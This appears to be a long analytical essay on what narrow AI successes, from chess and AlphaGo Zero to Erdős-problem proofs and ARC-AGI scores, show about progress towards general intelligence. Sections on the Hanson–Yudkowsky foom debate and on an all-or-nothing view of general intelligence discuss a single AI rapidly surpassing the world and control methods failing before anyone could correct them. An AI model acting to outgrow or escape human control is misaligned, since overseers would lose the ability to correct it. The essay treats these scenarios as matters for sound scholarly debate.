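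Selection also affects which problems AI systems solve. Tao warned in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones have never had serious study. A problem may have been open for fifty years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. He said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI systems are good at going through long lists of problems to find the easy ones. Bloom likewise says many of the early AI solutions were to obscure problems and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

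That explanation doesn't work for every case. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the result as having shaken the mathematical world. Many mathematicians had published work on the conjecture, so it can't have stayed open for lack of effort.

The First Proof project comes closer to controlled conditions. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved in their own research but have never posted online, so the answers are unlikely to be in any training data. In the second round, according to Tao, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade from expert referees. This is a good result, but four systems took part, and a problem counted if any of them passed. The figure is therefore slightly subject to the "at least one success"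 problem, and an individual system may have passed on fewer than seven.

### Four hypotheses

The worked example had a single hypothesis, that a particular method is general. People who cite a success in arguments about AI often have others in mind:

- General intelligence is possible in a machine.
- General intelligence in machines is near.
- The method behind the success will eventually produce it.
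- General intelligence needs only a few basic parts.

One success can be strong evidence for one of these and almost none for another.

Unreported failures matter least for the claim that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes recent results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. One genuine contribution of this kind proves the claim, even if a thousand other attempts failed. It should also sway anyone who thought machines could never be generally intelligent because they could never do original mathematics. But many people already believe a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does, so the result should change their views little.

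A narrow success is evidence that general intelligence is near to the extent that it came earlier than people expected, and a missed date is evidence against. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would often pass for people in short typed conversations, and that by the end of the century people would commonly speak of machines as thinking. *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001) treats the failure of the first prediction as evidence that human-level AI was not coming soon. The paper also holds that the second prediction came true, and that this supports the view that computers already had some intelligence. These conclusions are consistent, because computers could have some intelligence without being close to matching people.

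A success can even be evidence against the method that produced it, once we know how much effort it took. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach their models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. If the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to build in each skill beforehand. A better Excel score would then mean a more useful product, but the effort behind it would suggest that the method still didn't produce models that could learn as people do.

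Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks the reply overlooks that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, and another when they move to a different laboratory.

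He also discusses the objection that it may be cheaper to train a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. This weakens his inference, because a company might pay for the training even if its models could learn without it. Patel accepts the point for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs also require a lot of knowledge specific to one company. His doubts are about the method and the next few years, since he expects human-like AI within a decade or two. This hypothesis is especially hard to assess for OpenAI's mathematical results, because outsiders don't know exactly which method they would be gaining confidence in.

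The claim that general intelligence needs only a few parts would be true if, for example, one learning procedure and enough data could produce all the abilities we care about. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues against this claim and specifies in advance some results that would count against its own position. One would be a new model that improved by similar proportions at robot tasks and formal reasoning, using the same trained network for both and no extra training for either. Another would be a correlation above 0.7 between scores for causal reasoning and scores for connecting words to what they refer to, across at least ten families of leading models within a year. Even a brilliant mathematical proof would satisfy neither condition, because both concern whether different abilities improve together. Researchers have begun to measure this in current systems.

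### Roitblat's objection

Herbert Roitblat, who has written a book on general AI, rejects the assumption made so far that success is evidence about how a machine succeeded. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test is a case of *affirming the consequent*. The inference is that a generally intelligent machine would pass the test, and this machine passed, so this machine is generally intelligent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine without general intelligence may also be able to pass, just as a student with full marks may have had the answer key. He concludes that benchmarks are of "no value" for inferring that general intelligence is the cause of correct answers.

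He has good examples. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the best chess programs turned out to work by searching a tree of possible moves. Another example is Winogrande, a common-sense benchmark in which a machine must decide what an ambiguous word refers to. In a typical sentence of this kind, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Common sense suggests that "they" are the councilmen, but a program could also get this right because "feared" tends to appear near "councilmen" in its training text.

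Roitblat is right as a point of logic. But scientists constantly reason from effects back to causes, and they claim only that the effect makes the cause more probable. If only one child in the house could reach the cookie jar, an empty jar would be strong evidence that this child took the cookies.

Neuroscientists have had the same dispute about *reverse inference*, or inferring what someone is thinking or feeling from activity in part of the brain. In a simple example from *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, a researcher finds that fear activates a certain region and concludes that activity there means fear, until another experiment finds that a child's laughter activates it too. Similarly, many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, but later work found that effort without conflict also produced it. Some researchers decided that all such inferences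 were invalid, a conclusion that *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls "overly pessimistic and unwarranted".

The alternative is to estimate the probabilities. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely a mental process is, given the brain activity and the task the person was doing. *Inflammation and Depression* finds the same reasoning throughout medicine and says that a central question is whether an effect can come about in more than one way. Each likely alternative weakens the inference, but the inference still has some value as long as the proposed cause makes the effect more probable than the alternatives do.

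A test score would have "no value", then, only if a non-general machine were exactly as likely to get it as a general one. Roitblat shows only that another explanation is possible. For ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles about patterns on coloured grids, he imagines people working out all the sensible patterns in advance and labelling each with its answer, so that the machine just reports what they decided. He calls this plausible. But a full-sized grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours can take 10⁹⁰⁰ forms, and he doesn't estimate how many of them people would have to label.

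Roitblat also relies on this kind of reasoning. He writes that the claim that these models genuinely understand is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, and he calls for careful experiments to test whether an ability is general. Both remarks make sense only if behaviour can be evidence.

His objection works better as a warning about probability estimates. People judge how likely a shortcut is from the shortcuts they can think of, so their estimates tend to be too low. Anyone who agreed with Hofstadter in 1979 would have put the chance of a narrow machine winning at chess close to zero.

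Roitblat also warns against giving the machine credit for work that people did. In one study of medical diagnosis, researchers compared a language model working alone with physicians who could consult the same model. The researchers had spent a long time perfecting their prompt, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat thinks the study measured the quality of the prompts.

The Erdős benchmark addresses both worries fairly well. Nobody had published a solution to any of the conjectures, and the models worked without human guidance. They could still have succeeded by combining known techniques in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often do this, which makes it hard to say how much of a solution is new.

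### Moving the goalposts

People can also learn too little from a success, as Aaronson says sceptics do. A lot of money may depend on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an agreement under which Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and an expert panel must then verify the claim.

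If a general and a non-general machine are equally likely to succeed at a task, they are also equally likely to fail at it, and by Bayes' rule neither result is evidence about whether a machine is general. So a sceptic who cites a machine's failure at a task as a sign that it isn't general has to count a later success at that task as evidence that it is, to be consistent.

She may still have good reason to change her mind about a test if she learns something besides the fact that the machine succeeded. Suppose she thought a non-general machine would win at chess only 5 per cent of the time. A computer wins, and her confidence that its method is general goes from 10 per cent to 67. Then she finds out that a fast search through possible moves is enough to win, so a machine that could do nothing else would have won about 90 per cent of the time, as often as a general one. The likelihood ratio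 drops to 1, and her confidence returns to 10 per cent.

She might also learn something when an expected consequence doesn't follow. Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work, but when the model arrived, it couldn't. He admits complaints about moving goalposts are often fair, but he thinks the reasonable conclusion in this case was that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

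It can be hard to tell this kind of learning from an excuse. The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between changes to a theory that make new predictions and changes that only fit awkward observations. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth had also adjusted their theory, by adding small extra circles to the planets' paths, but on this account their additions predicted nothing new. By analogy, changing a test of intelligence is legitimate if the change comes with a positive theory and new predictions.

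The essay's example of doing this properly is ARC-AGI. After OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80 per cent on the original puzzles in late 2024, the organisers brought out a second version. A third, designed to test exploration and planning, followed in March 2026, and leading models were scoring below 1 per cent on it when the essay appeared. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had reached 62.7 per cent under standard conditions by September, though the foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Anyone who took the low scores in the spring as evidence that models couldn't explore or plan should now give the newer model credit, unless they can show that it used a shortcut.

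Kruer's response to the Navier–Stokes proof does reasonably well by this standard. Wei had published the idea behind it, his verifier's law, the year before, so nobody invented it to explain away this proof. The idea also leads to the prediction that AI will improve more slowly at work where people struggle to specify a good result. If AI then does very well at such work and the same sceptics find some new feature that made it easy, the accusation of moving goalposts will be much stronger.

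Someone who has revised their tests several times also has reason to trust their next one less. Suppose they said that only a general intelligence could win at chess, then said the same about holding a conversation, and each time decided afterwards that a narrower machine could do it. If a machine succeeds at the next task they name, the success will be weaker evidence of general intelligence than they now suppose, but as long as machines keep failing at it, the failures are also weaker evidence that general intelligence is far away.

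## The first-step fallacy

Some critics deny that a better chess program is any closer to general intelligence than a worse one, so they see no point in calculating how much a win at chess should raise anyone's confidence about reaching it. In their view, people who think otherwise commit the *first-step fallacy* by treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence without showing that such a path exists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who emphasized this idea, credited it to the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

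### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation himself, and organised a conference on it at MIT in 1952. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled that early results were good. Researchers simulated by hand a program that used little more than a Russian–English dictionary, and experts in the subject of the translated text could usually make sense of the output with effort.

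By the end of the 1950s, Bar-Hillel had concluded that fully automatic translation of human quality was not coming in the foreseeable future. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), he rested his case on one sentence, "The box was in the pen." In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, since no dictionary or grammar supplied the relevant knowledge about sizes.

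Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and that people's knowledge is in a sense infinite anyway. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

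Bar-Hillel also had an explanation for his colleagues' optimism. If each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible English translations, the sentence has 2²⁰ possible versions, or about a million. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three possible translations each, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99.99 per cent of the versions, so the job looks almost finished. But the last few words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel compared this mistake to what other researchers had named the "80 per cent fallacy", because the last fifth of the work takes many times the effort of the rest. He thought a few per cent would always be out of reach.

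His pessimism held up for a long time. More than thirty years later, Macklovitch (1996) still agreed with him in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. Today's language models have no trouble with his sentence about the box and the pen. That sentence is no longer a fair test, because it has been in print for over sixty years, but the models also handle new sentences of the same kind. By 2021 even Mitchell, who thinks the first-step fallacy is still common, listed translation among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

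Researchers achieved good machine translation by having machines learn from text. In 1959 Bar-Hillel had encouraged basic research on machines that would learn to translate, but in 1962 he called speculation about using them "premature" at best.

### The monkey and the moon

Dreyfus extended the criticism to the whole of AI. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, had predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus thought such researchers imagined themselves inching along a continuum with AI at the end, so that any improvement in a program, "no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

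The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An early success came from a particular method.
2. That method has a ceiling, and general intelligence lies above it.
3. The remaining obstacle, common sense, differs in kind from the problems the method has solved, so more of the same work will not overcome it.
4. The success is therefore not progress towards general intelligence.

In Bar-Hillel's case, the method used dictionaries and grammar rules, and the obstacle was the background knowledge that readers bring to a text.

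The monkey comparison makes the conclusion look obvious because we already know that the tallest trees are a little over 100 metres high, that the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and that getting there takes a rocket. Nobody has similar knowledge about AI, so anyone who uses the comparison is assuming the second and third premises and still has to give reasons for them.

Even with all three premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a method can fall short of a goal and still contribute something that a later method needs. For example, biologists usually explain primates' grasping hands as an adaptation to life in trees, and people eventually used such hands to build rockets. The argument also needs the premise that nothing useful carries over from the old method to whatever eventually produces common sense.

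A more modest version of the charge doesn't depend on most of this argument. It is only that an early success doesn't by itself show that the path continues. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether the path does continue. A sceptic who says there has been no progress at all needs the full argument.

### Papert's answer to Dreyfus

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) is a long and scathing reply to Dreyfus by Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught. Papert's main complaint was that Dreyfus would see one method fail at a problem and conclude that no method could solve it.

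Dreyfus had sorted intelligent activities into four areas and held that digital computers could manage only two of them. He put checkers (draughts) in an area they could manage and chess in one they couldn't, because a chess program can't examine every line of play and may leave out the one that matters. Papert replied that this was a difference of degree. A typical position allows about 7 legal moves in checkers and about 30 in chess. To look six moves ahead, a program that considers every legal move must examine 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. Chess therefore takes about 6,200 times as much work, but a faster computer or a better way of choosing moves might make up the difference. Papert wrote that Dreyfus was judging all possible digital computers by the "puny machines" of their first decade.

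Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". While his next paper was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's method for finding the limits of computers had given the wrong answer. If it wasn't one because it couldn't beat the world champion, Dreyfus was denying only that machines would surpass the best people, and AI could succeed without surpassing them.

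Papert made a similar point about betting on horses. Dreyfus had argued that a machine would have to leave out some facts that might decide a race, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people leave out such facts too, and sometimes do worse than other people.

Dreyfus also thought that AI had stagnated after its early successes. Papert compared this view to a misunderstanding of aviation. The first aviators built whole aeroplanes and flew them, while the engineers of the 1960s worked on specialised problems in supersonic flight and couldn't have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who judged engineers by the aeroplanes they had each built alone would think the field was in decline.

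Papert was right about chess, since Deep Blue, a digital computer that relied on a great deal of search, beat Kasparov. But he had shown only that Dreyfus's second and third premises lacked support, not that the programs of 1968 would lead to general intelligence. In the following decades, programs of that kind ran into much the same obstacle Bar-Hillel had described. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, which followed rules written down by specialists. As Mitchell recounts, these systems often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense they hadn't put into the rules.

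Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the methods of his time, but he also claimed that significant progress in the two difficult areas would have to wait for a completely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example. Language models are loosely inspired by the brain, but they run on digital computers.

### Mitchell's version and the replies

In 2021, Mitchell listed this as the first of four fallacies about AI. She noted that people had greeted Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle was common sense, which she took to include infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other agents, and the ability to form general concepts and draw analogies.

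Mitchell also noted that "common sense" had become an umbrella term for whatever AI systems lack. This is a problem for the third premise because, if the term is used that way, common sense will always be the remaining obstacle, however much AI systems improve.

A forum post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* (2021), argued that Mitchell overlooked how much carries over from one task to another. Once researchers had solved chess, they could apply the same techniques to other problems that involve searching through possible moves. DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which also mastered chess and many Atari games. This counts against the premise that nothing carries over, but it shows only that techniques carry over among similar problems. The reviewer gives no reason to think that understanding a sentence about a playpen is a problem of that kind.

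In this case the method carried over, but the network that learned Go couldn't play an Atari game, so DeepMind trained a new one. A method can be much more general than any one system built with it. Deep learning is a bigger example. Mitchell herself credits it with the previous decade's advances in speech recognition, translation, chatbots, game playing and protein folding. AlexNet's success with images in 2012 was therefore a step towards machines that translate and converse, even though AlexNet could do neither. Deep Blue's search through chess positions contributed far less to such machines. It can take years to find out whether an early success was a first step.

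GPT-3 raised a different difficulty for Mitchell's argument. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, it could often do the next one without further training. Another forum reply to her paper cited this as a reason to see GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. This ability is better evidence than a win at chess, because a system with a shortcut for a single task would be very unlikely to have it. It isn't conclusive, though, since GPT-3's training text may have included similar tasks.

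The reviewer suggests that if human general intelligence is 100 per cent, chess might be 0.001 per cent and GPT-3 about 1 per cent. GPT-3 would then be a thousand times more general than a chess program and only a hundred times less general than a person. The reviewer admits that the figures come from a "dumb heuristic". A more serious problem is that the calculation puts chess, GPT-3 and people on a single scale, which Mitchell thinks is unjustified. The reviewer still agrees that the first-step fallacy is real, and that researchers should expect diminishing returns where they tend to expect steady progress.

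The other forum reply also raised the possibility that mathematics and physics might be easy for machines, given that chess and Go had been. Someone objected that mathematics is open-ended, unlike finite games such as chess and Go. The proofs of 2026 suggest that this difference mattered less than the objector thought, perhaps because Lean can check each attempt.

### What is still missing in 2026

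Mitchell began her paper with three long-promised technologies that had proved harder than people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. The cars and companions have since arrived, but no robot can yet look after an ordinary home. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday visual scenes among the things AI systems still struggle with. The second is close to the infant knowledge of objects and space that Mitchell had in mind.

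Her complaint that machines can't transfer what they have learned to new situations is only partly true. GPT-6 Astra's score on the third version of ARC-AGI would be hard to explain if the model couldn't transfer anything. But the separate practice environments Patel described suggest that transfer was still weak in late 2025.

Charades is harder to judge. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that it requires abilities far beyond those of any AI system. Language models now have the necessary linguistic skill, but acting out a film title with a body is a robotics problem, and how well these models understand what people are thinking is still in dispute.

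Conversation and translation matter most for the argument, because critics had cited them as evidence that the remaining obstacle differed in kind from those already overcome. Machines have since overcome most of that obstacle by learning from much more text with much more computation. Either the obstacle didn't differ in kind, or conversation takes less common sense than people believed. Machines still have trouble with housework, which is consistent with both explanations.

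### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the continuum for another reason. Many discussions of AI assume that a system progresses from narrow ability to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence, which exceeds people at practically everything. This assumption requires a single scale on which every mind has a place. Even the idea that intelligence might grow exponentially requires such a scale, because one quantity has to grow.

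Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, ranking minds requires deciding how much each one counts, and the ranking can depend on that decision. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 2 at housework, and another scores 5 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the first system leads with an average of 5.5 to 5. If housework counts double, the second leads with 5 to about 4.3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no choice of weights is the correct one.

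Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of *savant systems*, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short of them at others. Schneider counts today's chatbots among them. She warns that anyone who expects AI to resemble an ordinary person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, because it might never go through such a stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven ability "strange intelligence" and expect AI to keep it.

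Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives the wrong label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that we can't infer much about a program's general abilities from one strange failure or one excellent test score.

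The strength of the second conclusion depends on how closely abilities correlate across AI systems. If systems that are good at mathematics were usually good at everything else too, we could infer a lot from one score, and a single scale would lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the correlations to be weak, but they need to be measured.

Progress is also possible to judge without a single scale. If a new system does better than an old one at every task, it is better overall however the tasks are weighted. Dreyfus denied the continuum because he saw a gap between what computers could do and what they never would, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny any sharp break between narrow and general intelligence.

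They cite Bostrom as someone who assumes a single scale, since he describes machines reaching the human level and then the combined level of all humanity. But the passages they quote don't show him inferring much from chess. Bostrom groups chess programs with calculators and bat sonar, as things that outperform people in narrow domains. He says the further issues arise only with machines general enough to replace people in all domains.

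### General intelligence as all or nothing

Other AI-risk thinkers deny the continuum as firmly as Dreyfus did. One LessWrong contributor shares Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI will be extremely hard to control. In 2023 the contributor traced this pessimism to the belief that a machine either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between.

The contributor compares this to *Turing-completeness*. A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short can't, however much memory it has. The contributor believes human reasoning crossed a similar threshold. People can form a simplified model of whatever they come across, for example by treating a mass of traders as a market, and use it to plan. When a problem is too big for their memory, they can use pen and paper.

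On this view, language models have not crossed the threshold. If someone tells a model that a nonsense word stands for −1, the model can do arithmetic with the word, but only because its training had already given it a place to put new names and numbers. The contributor thinks language models do everything this way, with an enormous stock of learned patterns and no way to develop new ones, and that making them bigger won't change this.

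These are nearly Dreyfus's second and third premises, but the contributor draws a frightening conclusion from them. If researchers find the missing component, it will be able to use that whole stock of patterns from the start, and the resulting machine might surpass people almost immediately. Methods of control that worked on earlier systems could then fail before anyone could correct them. Accusing someone of the first-step fallacy doesn't answer this kind of worry, because the contributor could agree with Dreyfus that a chess program is no closer to general intelligence than a calculator and still disagree with him about whether to be afraid.

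Commenters on the post doubted that the threshold exists. One pointed out that computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that combining them with planning programs produced no sudden leap. The contributor answered that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that crossing the threshold requires a special kind of planning that can use any new model. Another commenter thought it odd to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence.

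The view is also hard to test. The contributor concedes that a weak general intelligence and a very advanced narrow system would look much the same from outside. Even success at a newly invented game would prove little, because the game might resemble others in the training data. A machine that invented a new field of science would settle the matter, but the contributor expects it to be too powerful to stop.

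Some successes in mathematics therefore matter more on the all-or-nothing view than on most others. The contributor holds that inventing a new field of mathematics takes the same machinery as reasoning about anything else, so a system that could do it would already be generally intelligent. In 2023 the contributor also counted language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that they weren't generally intelligent. The Navier–Stokes proof weakens that evidence, but because it built on an approach people developed, the contributor could still describe it as an extension of known patterns. It would be much harder to say this of a machine that founded a new branch of mathematics on its own.

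## The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, supported his side of an old disagreement with Hanson. Hanson thought the program was hardly any evidence for either side. Yudkowsky's argument is the clearest candidate for an example of an AI-risk thinker reading too much into a narrow success.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

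AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how each improves the other. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries moves and replies, and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. It starts with the moves the network rates highly, then concentrates on those that turn out well. After 1,600 trials, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

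Looking ahead like this usually leads to a better move than the network would have picked alone, so the search can act as the network's teacher. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search ends up giving it 60 per cent. Training adjusts the network to rate that move more highly, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves. For each position, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

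(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. The first part is zero if the estimate was exactly right. In the second part, p is the probability the network gave to a move, π is the probability the search gave to it, and Σ is the sum over all the moves. This part is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The full formula also has a small penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.

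The network started by playing at random. After 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences and later preferred some that nobody had known. It was slow to understand ladders, though human players learn this type of capture near the beginning.

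DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a method of scoring, and the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. It gave the program no other human knowledge about playing Go, but it did use what people had learned about building Go programs. The network's design came from image recognition, and other researchers had introduced the kind of search it used for Go about ten years earlier.

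### Yudkowsky's argument

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Foom* is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden increase in one AI's ability, over weeks or hours, that leaves it far more capable than anything else in the world. He thought this likely, mainly because an AI could improve its own design, and the improved AI could then do the same again. Hanson expected AI to improve through many teams that traded with one another, so no single system would get far ahead.

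Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, starts by noting how simple the program is. It has one network where earlier versions had two, and it uses no human games or human-designed features. He recalls Hanson arguing that a system's architecture, its basic design, matters much less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components. Yet DeepMind had improved the architecture, discarded centuries of Go knowledge, and got a stronger player. "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," Yudkowsky had said, and he thought the result bore this out.

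He also argued that on Hanson's view a single laboratory shouldn't get far ahead, because it would need components from all over the economy, but AlphaGo Zero needed very few. In only about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so much better than people that the contest was no longer interesting. No AI had redesigned itself along the way. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing, but people had written its learning method, and it couldn't change that method.

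Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game in which a program can practise against itself. He replied that people still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. A defender of Hanson could say that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast mind would be slow to learn. Yudkowsky answered that people should then write this down as an assumption on which the world's survival might depend, and watch for evidence against it.

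He did not claim that AlphaGo Zero was generally intelligent, and wrote that it "clearly isn't a general AI". He argued that if progress is slow and specialised even for systems with general intelligence, it should be at least as slow for systems without it, but progress in Go was not. He was using a narrow success as evidence that general intelligence needs only a few basic parts and could improve quickly, not that it was about to arrive. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and took this to mean that the truth was even further from Hanson's view than his own was.

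The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. Architecture clearly mattered a great deal for Go. DeepMind tested it directly by training different networks on the same games. A newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97 per cent of the time.

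Leaving out human knowledge seems to have mattered less. AlphaGo Master, another version, used the same architecture and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-designed features. Master was rated 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. So most of the improvement was already present in a program that still used human knowledge. These results support the claim that a program can do without that knowledge, but they are weak evidence that the knowledge was bad.

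The comparison between three days and several centuries also changes if one counts games instead of time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious player playing two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000. AlphaGo Zero needed over a hundred times as many. Another commenter objected that the number of games matters little, because strong players learn mostly from solving problems and discussing positions. Either way, people learn more from each game, and the program was fast because a computer can play so many.

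Training AlphaGo Zero also took a lot of hardware. Yudkowsky begins his post by saying that it uses four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but that is what it needs to play, not to train. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, the 4.9 million training games would take more than 12 years to play one after another. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at a time.

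A week after DeepMind's paper came out, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program based on it. Volunteers then spent many months training the program on their own computers. The quick release supports Yudkowsky's point about simplicity, since one person could write the program in a few days. But it also suggests that simple methods are easy to copy, which makes it harder for the laboratory that finds one to stay far ahead.

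### Hanson's reply

Hanson said the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, often makes better predictions. None had brought general intelligence close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed for general intelligence.

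He accepted that architecture matters a lot in a simple tool, but argued that most software solves problems through complicated combinations of tools, where the main difficulty is managing detail. Even AlphaGo Zero is a small combination of a network and a search. Without the search, its network was rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

Hanson had already explained the reasoning behind this in a conversation recorded in notes by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation. He believes that the brain has many different modules and that a single mental task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one. For example, if a job has ten stages that take a minute each, making one stage instantaneous only cuts the total from ten minutes to nine. Brilliant play at Go might likewise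 be an improvement to just one module.

Hanson concluded that the evidence to look for is how complex the strongest *broad* systems are. The human brain is arguably one such system, and AI would provide more examples as it became broader. One capable program that relies mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence on this question, because even if general intelligence needs thousands of parts, some simple programs would still be very good at one thing. He granted that neither his view nor Yudkowsky's could easily be proven wrong.

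Hanson had already distinguished narrow from broad software before AlphaGo Zero. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier post about AlphaGo, he compared a Go program to one firm's product and a general intelligence to a whole nation's economy, arguing that a single invention can transform a product but rarely makes much difference to a nation. He asked those who expected a foom to collect data on many software projects and show that some AI programs gave unusually large and general gains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he conceded that AlphaGo was "a lump", a bigger jump than steady progress would produce, but said that computing had produced similar jumps for 70 years.

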